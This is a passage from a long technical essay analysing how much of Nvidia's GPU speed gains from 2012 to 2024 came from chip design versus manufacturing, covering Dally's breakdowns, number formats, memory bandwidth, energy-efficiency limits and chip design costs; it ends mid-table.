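Between 2012 and 2024 the peak speed of Nvidia's GPUs at running neural networks rose about 5,000-fold, and Dally attributes only a factor of three to better manufacturing. The 5,000-fold figure counts a 4-bit operation as equal to a 32-bit one. Excluding the gains from shorter numbers, sparsity and a second die, speed rose about 39-fold, doubling every 2.3 years. Dally's factor of three is a reasonable estimate of how much manufacturing improved energy efficiency. But manufacturing also packed about ten times as many transistors into each square millimetre, and the new designs could not have reached these speeds without them.

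### Dally's two breakdowns

At the Hot Chips conference in August 2023, Dally showed that the peak inference rate of a single Nvidia GPU had risen 1,000-fold in ten years, from the K20X to the H100. The previous year's version of the chart, in Dally (2022), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, had ended with the A100 and a 317-fold gain in eight years. In his 2026 lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* he extended the chart to Blackwell and 5,000-fold in twelve years. He gave no separate figure for instructions that time, but the other factors imply one:

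5,000 ÷ (32 × 3 × 2 × 2) ≈ 13

| Source of the gain | 2023 version, ten years | 2026 version, twelve years | Doublings in the 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 | 5.0 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | about 13 | 3.7 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Structured sparsity | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Second die | – | 2 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 5,000 | 12.3 |

Manufacturing contributed a factor of 3 to the 5,000-fold gain, or 1.6 of 12.3 doublings, which is about 13 per cent. The factors multiply, so comparing 3 with 5,000 directly makes its share look negligible.

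A thousandfold gain in ten years means doubling every year. This pace has become known as Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on Nvidia's own blog, Merritt credits IEEE Spectrum with the name and a *Wall Street Journal* column with popularising it. Unlike Moore's law, Huang's law has no fixed unit, because Dally's chart counts whichever operation each GPU performs fastest.

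| GPU | Year | Process | Peak rate (trillion operations a second) | Operation counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 28 nm | 3.94 | 32-bit |
| M40 | 2015 | 28 nm | 6.84 | 32-bit |
| P100 | 2016 | 16 nm | 21.2 | 16-bit |
| V100 | 2017 | 16 nm | 125 | 16-bit matrix |
| Quadro RTX 8000 | 2018 | 16 nm | 261 | 8-bit matrix |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 1,248 | 8-bit matrix, sparse |
| H100 | 2022 | 5 nm | 4,000 | 8-bit matrix, sparse |
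| Blackwell | 2024 | 4 nm | about 20,000 | 4-bit matrix, sparse, two dies |

In this series, the best evidence for Dally's view is the three GPUs he groups under 16 nanometres. The peak rate rose twelvefold between the P100 and the RTX 8000, in about two years and without a new node. Larger or faster-running chips contributed a factor of roughly 1.5, judging by how much the rate for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rose between the same two GPUs in data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Matrix instructions and 8-bit numbers therefore contributed the remaining factor of roughly eight.

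### Peak rates and achieved speed

A chip's peak rate is the speed it would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy in every clock cycle. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* points out that this never happens when a chip is serving users, because units wait for memory, for other chips and for the next batch of work.

The chart can also overstate how much faster existing programs run. Its peak rate rises tenfold from the V100 to the A100, but *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that six standard AI workloads ran only 1.2 to 2.2 times faster on the A100. The smallest gain was on a recommendation system and the largest on speech recognition. Much of the gap arises because the chart switches at this point from dense 16-bit numbers to sparse 8-bit ones. In dense 16-bit matrix arithmetic, the peak rose only 2.5 times, close to the best measured result.

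Memory matters even more when a language model writes text. With a single user, the chip uses each weight it reads in only one multiplication, as Dally explained in Singapore. Memory bandwidth rose 32-fold, from 250 gigabytes a second in Kepler, the K20X's generation, to about 8 terabytes a second in Blackwell. Storing each weight in 4.5 bits instead of 32 lets the chip read about 7.1 times as many weights with the same bandwidth. The maximum speed for one user therefore rose about 230-fold (32 × 7.1), not 5,000-fold. A chip that serves many users at once can reuse each weight and get closer to its arithmetic limit.

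Better software also raises achieved speed, but neither breakdown includes it. Dally reported that the H100's results on MLPerf, an independent set of benchmarks, improved by a factor of 2.5 to 3 in six months on unchanged hardware. According to his 2023 slides, the H100 trained networks up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had in its first submission. By then, software alone had made the A100 up to 2.5 times faster. If both maximums come from the same test, the new hardware contributed a factor of about 2.7, not far below the 3.2 on the chart.

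Peak arithmetic can also understate progress. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that rates chips on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, on this index, the industry's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The capacity to run agents per unit of 8-bit computing capacity therefore grew about 1.8-fold.

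### The gain within one number format

Dividing the 5,000 by Dally's factors for formats, sparsity and the second die gives:

5,000 ÷ (32 × 2 × 2) ≈ 39

The figure of 39 measures only how quickly one die improved at the same arithmetic. But if a network works as well with 4-bit weights as with 32-bit ones, its users benefit from the whole gain.

The answer depends on how much of the gain came from smaller number formats, and Dally's own account is not quite consistent. He said in Singapore that successive halvings of the bits gained factors of 4, 4 and "almost 4", which multiply to about 60, not 32. The gain on the chips themselves is smaller. The first version of Blackwell multiplies matrices only four times faster with 4-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. When Epoch AI compares chips by price, it multiplies each chip's operations by their width in bits, so going from 32 bits to 4 counts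 as a factor of 8.

| Credit given to formats | Left for instructions | Gain without formats, sparsity and second die | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, in proportion to the bits | 52 | 156 | 1.6 years |
| 32, Dally's total | 13 | 39 | 2.3 years |
| about 60, Dally's separate steps | 7 | 21 | 2.7 years |

Epoch AI avoids this problem by tracking each format separately. Performance in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic has grown by 36 per cent a year, doubling every 2.3 years, and performance in 32-bit arithmetic has followed a similar trend. The exact match with the middle row is partly luck, because Dally's figure of 39 includes matrix instructions, which Epoch AI's trend leaves out.

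In the same data, the B200, a Blackwell GPU, is 16 times as fast as the K20X in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, or 8 times as fast per die. It is no faster than the H100 at this, even though it has two dies to the H100's one. In dense 16-bit matrix arithmetic, however, the B200 is about 18 times as fast as the V100 of 2017. Per die, it is 9 times as fast, a doubling every 2.1 years. Nvidia evidently used the extra silicon for matrix units rather than for faster general arithmetic.

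GPUs have also become more expensive, so buyers have gained less than the rise in performance. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300, a later Blackwell GPU, delivers about 200 times the performance of the P100, after adjusting for the width of the numbers, at about 5.5 times the price. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold in nine years. Across spending on AI chips, performance per dollar has grown by an average of 49 per cent a year since 2023. It grew only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as most new spending shifted to Blackwell. These figures use peak performance rates and, for most chips, a single estimated price.

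### Power

GPUs also became faster by using more power. Dally lists 300 watts for Kepler and 400 for the A100, and in his 2023 slides he lists 700 for the H100. Power therefore rose about 2.3-fold from Kepler to the H100, which reduces the thousandfold gain in the first breakdown to about 430-fold per watt. Neither breakdown has an entry for power, so it is unclear how they account for this increase.

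The energy figures in the previous section suggest an answer. Including overhead, each of the two operations in a 32-bit multiply-add costs 17.3 picojoules (34.6 ÷ 2), compared with 0.19 for an operation in the 8-bit matrix instruction. Formats and instructions together thus reduced energy per operation about 93-fold, whereas Dally's factors for them multiply to 200 (16 × 12.5). Adding the other factors, and the increase in power, gives:

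93 × 2.5 × 2 × 2.3 ≈ 1,070

This is very close to the thousandfold gain on the chart, though the energy figures are rough and leave out external memory, so the agreement may be partly coincidence. But 200 is too high as an energy saving, because the savings from formats and instructions overlap. On a GPU that spent 30 of every 34.6 picojoules on overhead, switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers would have saved only 9 per cent. Shorter numbers saved a larger share of the energy once matrix instructions had removed most of the overhead, so no single factor for formats is correct at every stage.

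Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading AI chips doubles about every two years, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives roughly the same rate. Ten years at 40 per cent a year is a 29-fold gain. The gap between that and a 430-fold gain is probably mostly due to number formats and sparsity, which Dally's chart counts in full. TSMC's figures imply that manufacturing alone has halved the power needed for the same work every five to six years since 2020. On that basis, manufacturing accounts for a little over a third of the doublings in Epoch AI's trend.

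### What manufacturing contributed

Dally measured process gain by performance per watt. He said Nvidia got a threefold gain in going from 28 to 4 nanometres, although one might expect about sevenfold from the ratio of the two numbers. He attributed the shortfall to the spacing of the metal wires, which he considers the dimension that matters. That spacing shrank by slightly less than a factor of three.

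But wires run in two directions. If their spacing falls to a third in both, up to nine times as many circuits fit in the same area. The chips bear this out:

| | K20X | Blackwell | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 7.1 billion | 208 billion | 29 |
| Silicon area | about 550 mm² | about 1,600 mm² | 2.9 |
| Transistors per mm² | 13 million | 130 million | 10 |

Dally's factor of two for the second die is also slightly low as a measure of the increase in silicon area, because each Blackwell die is nearly 50% larger than the K20X die.

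The additional transistors hold the matrix units that he credits to architecture. Dividing the total gain of 5,000 by 29 for transistors, 32 for formats and 2 for sparsity leaves a factor of 2.7. The increase in clock speed, from about 0.7 gigahertz on the K20X to close to 2 on Blackwell, could explain nearly all of that. By this accounting, matrix instructions hardly increased the work that each transistor does in a clock cycle.

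They kept power consumption manageable. If Nvidia had built 29 times as many transistors to Kepler's design and run them 2.7 times faster, the chip would have done about 79 times as much switching, at roughly a third of the energy per switch. Its power consumption would have risen 26-fold, from 300 watts to nearly 8 kilowatts. No cooling system described earlier could remove that much heat from two dies, so most of the transistors would have had to stay idle.

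Two hypothetical chips show how much the gains from design and manufacturing depend on each other. If Nvidia had moved Kepler's design to the 4-nanometre process, each die would have become about three times faster at the same power, as Dally says. If it had instead built Blackwell's design at 28 nanometres on the same area, the chip would have had a tenth of the transistors and, assuming the faster clock also came from manufacturing, a gain of about 185 times (5,000 ÷ 27). Design alone would have achieved far more than manufacturing alone, which supports Dally. But without the new processes, Blackwell would lose more than 96 per cent of its peak speed, so it is misleading to conclude that manufacturing contributed little.

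### The accelerator wall

*The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) is the most thorough attempt to separate the performance gains due to chip design from those due to manufacturing. It argues that specialised chips depend on better transistors much more than their designers tend to admit. If so, specialisation will hit its own limit, the "wall" of the title, soon after transistors stop improving.

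They began by estimating what a chip's physical properties alone should deliver. From the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs they built a model with four inputs: the process node, the die area or transistor count, the clock speed and the power limit. They then defined the return on design as:

return on design = measured gain ÷ gain expected from physical properties

If a new chip is ten times faster than an old one, and its transistors alone would make it eight times faster by the model's estimate, the return on design is 10/8, or 1.25. Everything except the transistors counts as design here, including algorithms, software and programming tools.

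| Type of chip | Measured gain in speed | Return on design | Further speed projected at 5 nm | Further energy efficiency projected at 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoders | up to 64 | none | 3–130 | 1.2–14 |
| GPUs drawing game graphics | 13–16 | 1.0–1.6 | 1.4–2.5 | 1.4–1.7 |
| Bitcoin-mining chips | 510 | 1.7 | 2–20 | 1.4–5 |
| Neural networks on FPGAs | 9–24 | up to 6 | 2.1–3.4 | 2.7–3.5 |

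Fuchs and Wentzlaff compared GPUs using frame rates from 24 games. Newer designs beat older ones on the same node, but the first design on each new node made poorer use of its transistors than the last design on the old one. These gains and losses cancelled out, so Nvidia's 16-nanometre Pascal used its transistors about as well as its 65-nanometre Tesla. In video decoding, the fastest chip had about 36 times as many transistors as the oldest, and the return on design for the best chips was below 1.

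Bitcoin mining shows how much specialisation can improve a chip and how quickly those gains run out. Miners repeat one fixed calculation, so a chip can be designed to do only that. The best mining chip did about 600,000 times as much work per square millimetre as an ordinary AMD processor. The first dedicated chips accounted for a factor of about 1,000. Later chips improved on them by a factor of 600, but better design contributed only a factor of about two to that improvement. Fuchs and Wentzlaff call the first jump non-recurring because a company can move from a general processor to a dedicated chip only once.

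Neural networks running on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), the reconfigurable chips described earlier, were the exception. Their return on design reached six within about two years, partly through mathematics such as a transform that reduces the number of multiplications in an image filter. In a blog post for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, Fuchs and Wentzlaff wrote that returns were still improving in deep learning because the field was young. They expected returns to flatten as it matured, since there are only so many good ways to map a calculation onto a fixed number of transistors. The extreme form of specialisation is a table that lists the output for every possible input, but each extra bit of input doubles the table's size.

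To make their projection, they plotted the best chips of each type against the physical model and extended the trend to 5 nanometres, which they took to be the last node. They used two curves, one for gains that keep pace with physical capability and one for gains that grow only with its logarithm, which is why some of the ranges are so wide. The model's transistor estimate has held up very well. It was about 100 billion for a large 5-nanometre chip, and each Blackwell die has 104 billion. But 5 nanometres was not the last node, and the projection for graphics looks too low. Epoch AI's data show that Nvidia's RTX 4090 of 2022 has more than seven times the peak 32-bit rate of the GTX 1080 Ti of 2017, though frame rates rise less than peak arithmetic.

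### Why the conclusions differ

Dally says that most of the gain came from design, while Fuchs and Wentzlaff say that most came from transistors. They disagree partly because they studied different workloads. Dally's chart covers neural networks, which still work when designers replace 32-bit numbers with 4-bit ones and leave half the values out. Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied graphics, video and Bitcoin mining, which need exact or nearly exact results and so cannot use either technique. Their game benchmarks also end in 2017, the year Nvidia introduced matrix instructions. By their formula, design would still account for a large gain on Dally's chart, roughly the 64-fold from number formats and sparsity.

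The rest of the disagreement is about how to measure the gain from a better manufacturing process. Dally counts the energy it saves, while Fuchs and Wentzlaff count all the additional work the new transistors could do. In their model, an 800-square-millimetre chip at 5 nanometres could in principle do about 1,000 times the work of a small 45-nanometre chip, but a power limit of 800 watts reduces that to about 300 times. Even with this limit, they credit manufacturing with every transistor the chip can use, including any it can use only because a better design saved energy elsewhere.

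*Defying Moore* shows how much the choice matters. According to its estimates, moving a circuit from 12 to 3 nanometres shrinks its area to 14 per cent but its power only to 43 per cent. A chip short of space therefore gains about sevenfold from the new process, and one short of power about 2.3-fold. A chip waiting for memory gains nothing, because faster memory does not require a newer node. For a typical language model, the article assumes that arithmetic limits 64 per cent of the work, memory 26 per cent and delays 10 per cent. Counting the faster clock, arithmetic speeds up 14.5 times, and delays shrink by a factor of perhaps 2.6:

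1 ÷ (0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.26 ÷ 1 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) ≈ 2.9

This is almost exactly Dally's factor of three, though the article reaches it by a different method and over fewer nodes. The article also describes Galileo, a 12-nanometre design that outperforms both the A100 and the H100 in its analysis. Galileo has been modelled but not manufactured, so this claim is weaker evidence than the measured comparisons in the previous section.

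Dally's method can therefore show how much an existing design would gain from a new node when power is the limit, while Fuchs and Wentzlaff's estimates what designers could still achieve if transistors stopped improving. For a chip that needed both better transistors and better design, neither method can determine how much each contributed.

Dally's latest figures give some support to Fuchs and Wentzlaff's expectation that returns on design fade as a field matures. The total gain rose fivefold between his breakdown ending with the H100 and the one ending with Blackwell. Halving the number of bits contributed a factor of 2, doubling the silicon contributed another factor of 2, manufacturing added a factor of 1.2, and instructions added only about 1.04. Instruction overhead is already down to about 11 per cent, so reducing it further can add little.

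## Calculated limits on specialisation and on efficiency

Dally estimates that lower-precision numbers, matrix instructions and sparsity together made Nvidia's GPUs about 800 times faster between 2012 and 2024. Experiments on language models suggest that these methods can provide at most a further factor of about 2.5 without making the models less accurate. Conventional transistors could in principle become about 200 times more energy-efficient than those in the H100, but most of that gain would need lower voltages and shorter wires than those in the industry's roadmap. Faster arithmetic hardly helps when a model generates text for one user, because the chips spend their time reading memory and waiting for one another.

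### Instructions, bits and zeros

Dally puts the instruction overhead of today's GPUs at about 11 per cent. A chip with no such overhead would therefore be at most 1.11 times as efficient, or 1.12 times if the figure is a share of the total.

Going from 4 bits to 2 looks more promising, because it would again cut the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter and that of storing or moving a number to half. In the experimental accelerator from Dally's group, arithmetic took 47 per cent of the energy. If handling data took all the rest, the whole chip would gain:

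1 ÷ (0.47 ÷ 4 + 0.53 ÷ 2) ≈ 2.6

This is optimistic, because the circuits that add up the products need longer numbers, and the scale factors do not shrink.

A 2-bit model is also less accurate than a 4-bit model of the same size. Frantar, Evci and colleagues (*Compression Scaling Laws*, 2025) measured the difference by training language models at several precisions and calculating how many 16-bit parameters would give the same prediction error. The last two columns of the table show that number multiplied by the speed of the arithmetic.

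| Bits for weights and activations | Worth of one parameter | Gain if halving the bits doubles speed | Gain if halving the bits quadruples speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.857 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 0.747 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 0.289 | 2.3 | 18.5 |
| 1 | 0.067 | 1.1 | 17.2 |

If moving from 4 bits to 2 only doubles speed, as moving from 8 bits to 4 did on the first Blackwell chips, 2-bit arithmetic is worse than 4-bit. If speed quadruples, 2-bit is better by a factor of 1.55. In either case, 1-bit is worse than 2-bit. On the energy estimate above, moving from 4 bits to 2 saves no energy, because each operation takes 1/2.6 of the energy but the model needs 2.6 times as many parameters (0.747 ÷ 0.289) to be as good. Frantar and colleagues used a simple rounding method, so better methods may improve these figures.

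Results from October 2026 suggest that even 4 bits may be too few for the largest training runs. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, tested components of two published 4-bit recipes in different combinations on a model with 430 million parameters. The best combination had a prediction error 1.07 per cent higher than 16-bit training, and Nvidia's recipe had one 1.41 per cent higher. They argue that part of this penalty remains however large the model or its training data. For example, suppose the ideal value of a weight is 0.25 and the format can store only whole numbers. While the weight rounds to 0, training pushes it up. Once it passes 0.5, it rounds to 1 and training pushes it back down. The rounded weight therefore keeps switching between 0 and 1 instead of settling on 0, the better value.

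Because of this lasting error, their formula, unlike earlier ones, predicts that the best precision rises with the training budget. Their largest model had only 0.9 billion parameters, so this is a long extrapolation. But in Nvidia's test of a 12-billion-parameter model, the gap between 4-bit and 8-bit training also widened towards the end.

Using fewer bits for the weights alone works better when a model only has to run, not train. In *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues trained three models whose weights took up about the same memory: 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, 12 billion at 4 bits and 31 billion at 1 bit. The 1-bit model beat the 4-bit one on nine of twelve tests, but it did worse on school mathematics (45 per cent against 49) and generated 61 tokens a second instead of 79. Frantar and colleagues' results for weights alone also imply that going from 4 bits to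 1 halves the memory needed for the same accuracy. *ParetoQ* (2025), by contrast, found that 1-bit weights reduce accuracy considerably, while 2-bit, 3-bit and three-valued weights often beat 4-bit ones at equal memory. The number format probably explains the disagreement, since Maskey and colleagues fitted the two available values to each set of weights.

None of this reduces the computing needed for training. Maskey and colleagues kept a full-precision copy of the weights throughout, so training took more computing than usual. According to *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026), the ParetoQ experiments gave the best results when about 90 per cent of the training budget went on full precision before the switch to few bits. Converting a finished model takes less computing but reduces accuracy. *TWLA* (2026) reports that Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept just over 92 per cent of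 its original accuracy when converted to three-valued weights and 4-bit activations.

Sparsity offers a small further gain. In Frantar and colleagues' experiments, a parameter was worth 0.871 of an ordinary one when half the weights were zero and 0.622 when three-quarters were. If speed doubles each time the number of remaining weights halves, going from half to three-quarters zeros gains a factor of 1.43 (2 × 0.622 ÷ 0.871). Hardware would gain less, because the researchers let the zeros fall almost anywhere in a row of weights. The pattern that Nvidia's chips use, two zeros in every four weights, gave a higher error at the same sparsity.

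### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law applies to any improvement that speeds up only part of a task, not just to programs that cannot run in parallel. If a share p of the running time becomes s times faster:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Attention in a language model, for example, consists of two matrix multiplications with a softmax between them. The softmax turns a list of scores into shares that add up to one, and it needs an exponential for every score. Suppose the matrix multiplications take 80 per cent of the time. Making them four times faster speeds up attention 2.5 times, and the softmax then takes half of the remaining time. Making them four times faster again adds only a factor of 1.6, and even with infinitely fast matrix units the total speedup could not exceed 5.

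This has happened on Nvidia's chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Blackwell doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but not of exponentials, so exponentials and on-chip memory traffic now limit attention. Programmers responded by approximating some exponentials with polynomials, which other circuits can calculate. Nvidia doubled the speed of the exponential units in the next version of Blackwell. According to *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026), Rubin doubles that speed again for 32-bit numbers and quadruples it for 16-bit ones, while matrix throughput per clock cycle also doubles. Designers can keep moving the bottleneck, but each move takes silicon they could have used for matrix units. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) reports that a 4-bit version of attention ran at most 2.13 times as fast as the 16-bit version on Blackwell, even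 though its matrix units are four times as fast at 4 bits.

### Why faster arithmetic does not speed up writing

A language model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once. The chips can use each weight they fetch for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic is the bottleneck. During decoding, the model writes one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For a single user, the chips have to read every weight in a conventional model to produce one token.

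Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from Nvidia's research division, express the time per token as:

time = the longer of (arithmetic, memory reading) + waiting for other chips

This example uses Llama 3 405B, Meta's model, with its 405 billion weights stored in 8 bits each and spread over 128 chips. Each chip reads 4 terabytes a second and performs 2,250 trillion operations a second.

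| Part of the work | Calculation | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 810 billion operations ÷ 288,000 trillion a second | 0.003 |
| Reading the weights | 405 gigabytes ÷ 512 terabytes a second | 0.79 |
| Synchronising the chips | 126 layers × 3 times × 1.5 microseconds | 0.57 |

The chips do the arithmetic while they read from memory, so it adds no time, and the total is 1.36 milliseconds per token, or about 740 tokens a second. Davies and colleagues calculate 743 to 776, depending on the length of the text. Doubling the speed of the arithmetic would not raise this rate. Quadrupling the memory bandwidth would raise it only 1.8 times, because the chips would still spend time synchronising. Davies and colleagues put the gain at about threefold if the chips can synchronise in about a microsecond or less. They conclude that 10,000 tokens a second would require smaller models,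 shorter texts or new algorithms.

Serving many users together helps, because the chips can use each weight they read for all of them. But each user has a separate cache, the model's record of that conversation. With 32 users and long conversations, the caches for this model take up 504 gigabytes, more than its weights. The chips then perform about 42 operations for every byte they read, but could perform about 560 in the same time, so more than 90 per cent of their arithmetic capacity goes unused.

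Dally described the same problem in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*. Blackwell reaches about 250 tokens a second per user, and he wants 2,500 to 5,000, which requires more bandwidth and faster communication. Storing weights in fewer bits helps even without faster arithmetic, because there is less data to read. Maskey and colleagues found that this advantage shrinks as the number of simultaneous requests grows, and disappears by 256 requests.

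Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, calculate that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. The capacity of a single DRAM die used to quadruple every three to six years, but the latest quadrupling will take more than ten years. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory cost 1.35 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, while ordinary memory became cheaper. Two start-ups, Cerebras and Groq, tried to avoid the problem by keeping everything in SRAM on the processor, but language models became too large for it and both had to add external memory.

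Ma and Patterson propose putting some computing circuits in the base die of each memory stack, which they estimate would cut the power for reading data to between a third and a half of its current level. The stack would be harder to cool, but decoding needs so little arithmetic that the circuits could run slowly. They also suggest stacking flash memory in the same way as DRAM, for ten times the capacity. Flash wears out when rewritten, so it would suit a model's fixed weights but not its caches. Both proposals are forms of heterogeneous integration, so Gargini's approach is more promising here than better arithmetic.

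### How efficient conventional transistors can become

All current processors use CMOS, the technology that pairs n-type and p-type transistors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how little energy a 4-bit operation could take by adding up the energy for switching transistors and for charging wires:

energy = switches × energy per switch + wires × length × capacitance per metre × V²

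| Quantity | Range | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Earlier theoretical estimates |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A minimal multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which a tenth may switch; control circuits could add ten times as many |
| Wires per operation | 30 to 3,000 | One for each switch |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Five times a gate spacing of 2.5 to 38 nanometres |
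| Capacitance per metre | 20 to 200 picofarads | Today's value, or a tenth of it |
| Voltage V | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | About 0.7 today |

They repeatedly drew random values from these ranges, and the geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. If a 16-bit operation needs 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, the limit is 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times.

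Much of the 207-fold gain comes from using the optimistic ends of the ranges. The roadmap projects a gate spacing of 38 nanometres and a supply of 0.6 volts. With those values, today's wire capacitance and 300 switches per operation, the same formula gives only about 11 times the efficiency of the H100. The calculation also leaves out data transfers to and from external memory, so a complete system would fall short of either figure. Nvidia's small 5-nanometre test chip has already come within a factor of 50 of the calculated limit, but it had no external memory and half its inputs were zeros.

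A more fundamental limit, Landauer's bound, is much lower. Erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) calculates this as 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. One operation at Ho and colleagues' limit would use about 75,000 times as much, because it switches many transistors, each with enough energy to be reliable, and charges the wires between them. Wires and voltages will therefore stop conventional chips from improving long before Landauer's bound does. Reversible circuits, which never erase information, could in theory use less energy than the bound. Markov describes laboratory examples that did so at about 4 degrees above absolute zero, but they did not scale to large circuits.

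### Why earlier limits gave way

Markov's review explains why engineers have passed so many supposed limits. The usual diffraction formula implies that a lens cannot focus 193-nanometre light onto a spot smaller than about 69 nanometres, so such light should not have been able to print transistors with 65-nanometre features. Manufacturers used it down to the 14-nanometre node by distorting the pattern on the mask so that the blurred image came out right, and by lighting the mask from an angle. The formula was correct, but the predicted limit relied on the assumption that the mask must look like the circuit.

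Ho and colleagues' limit depends on assumptions of this kind. It excludes reversible circuits, light-based connections, carbon nanotubes and computing inside memory, any of which might make it possible to exceed the limit. Dally does not consider alternatives to silicon competitive yet. Markov also gives examples of overly optimistic predictions, such as the industry roadmap's forecast of 10-gigahertz processors at the 45-nanometre node, where clock speeds stayed at 3 to 4 gigahertz. Such forecasts depended on solutions that nobody had yet found, and predictions of a 0.1-volt processor call for the same caution.

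Most limits derived from basic physics are too loose to matter. For example, two that Markov cites would allow Moore's law to continue for another 150 and 600 years. He considers the limits on communication much tighter. Signals take time to cross a machine, so even unlimited parallel hardware needs some minimum number of steps, t. Building in three dimensions instead of two reduces that to roughly t^(3/4), a useful but not dramatic gain that requires the number of layers to grow without limit. Markov expects the benefits of two or three layers to come from better yield, faster connections and mixing different kinds of die.

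### The cost of designing a chip

Dally estimates that a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years to design. Assuming each engineer costs $250,000 a year, that is $750 million, close to the highest estimate of design costs given earlier. This adds $750 to the cost of each chip if a million are made, but $75,000 if only 10,000 are made. Even a simpler accelerator that costs $300 million to design would need to recover $30,000 per chip over 10,000 chips, as much as a complete H100 sold for in 2023.

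Saving energy is not enough to win over GPU buyers. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years, a tenth of its price. Replacing it with an accelerator that used no electricity would save only that much, unless the accelerator also did more work for the money or the data centre was short of power. Markov expected that only general-purpose processors, GPUs, reconfigurable chips and memory would stay on the most advanced processes, and that companies would make specialised circuits on older ones.

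Changing algorithms shrink the market further. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, points out that AI models change every few months and discusses the "hardware lottery", in which research ideas succeed because they happen to suit existing chips. When an audience member in Singapore raised this, Dally called it "a very good thing". It benefits Nvidia, since researchers who design algorithms for GPUs leave less work for other accelerators.

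Automation can reduce the design effort. Chi and colleagues used a standard tool to turn a plain program for one layer of a neural network into a circuit for a reconfigurable chip. The circuit ran 108 times slower than a single processor core. After they restructured the program and added 28 instructions for the tool, the circuit ran about 90 times faster than the core. They have since built software that automates much of this restructuring.

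AI could take this much further, but Dally predicted in Singapore that AI agents would take over entry-level programming and not hardware design. That seems too cautious, because engineers describe circuits in languages much like programming languages, which an agent that can write software can also write. Dally's own experience suggests a better reason for doubt, which is that AI that wrote only the core of an accelerator would save almost no work. He said that an engineer could write the code for the core of his genomics accelerator in an afternoon, and that the hard part was the memory system and on-chip network around it.

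The time a chip project takes is harder to cut than its cost. The first chips usually arrive more than 18 months after design begins. If a project takes 18 months and manufacturing takes 6 of them, Amdahl's law means that AI could make the project at most three times faster, even if it did everything else instantly. As of late 2026, AI therefore seems more likely to make chip design cheaper than to make it fast enough to keep up with monthly changes in models.

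### Dally's replies

Dally accepts that the easy gains are gone. He said in Singapore that going from 32 bits to 16 "was really easy" and that whatever follows 4 bits will be harder. But he still sees "room for a bunch of doublings". He would not discuss some of the methods because they will appear in future GPUs.

He also said that one bit is not the limit, because arithmetic coding can store symbols in less than a bit each. Such coding gives common symbols short codes and rare ones long codes. A weight that can be −1, 0 or +1 needs 1.585 bits if all three values are equally common. In *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026) examined 29 models with such weights and found that zeros made up as much as 51.5 per cent of a model's weights. Their format uses one bit to record whether a weight is zero and, if it isn't, a second bit for its sign. The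 model with the most zeros therefore needs an average of 1.485 bits per weight. The format made text generation up to 1.27 times faster.

That is already almost the theoretical minimum for such a mix of values. Getting below one bit would require about 77 per cent of the weights to be zero, with the rest split evenly between −1 and +1. Dally is right that this is possible, but a model that sparse would probably lose accuracy. Coding also saves only storage and data movement, since the chip must decode the weights before multiplying them.

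Multiplying the most favourable factors for overhead, 2-bit arithmetic and sparsity gives 1.11 × 1.55 × 1.43, or about 2.5, little more than one doubling. That figure holds only if few bits and high sparsity work well together, which Frantar and colleagues did not test. Dally's further doublings would have to come mainly from other sources, such as memory closer to the processor, logarithmic numbers or more silicon in each package. He expects much of the gain to come from better models. His example is GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network that outperformed the earlier VGG with about a tenth of the operations.

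| Source of gain | Factor left | Basis |
|---|---|---|
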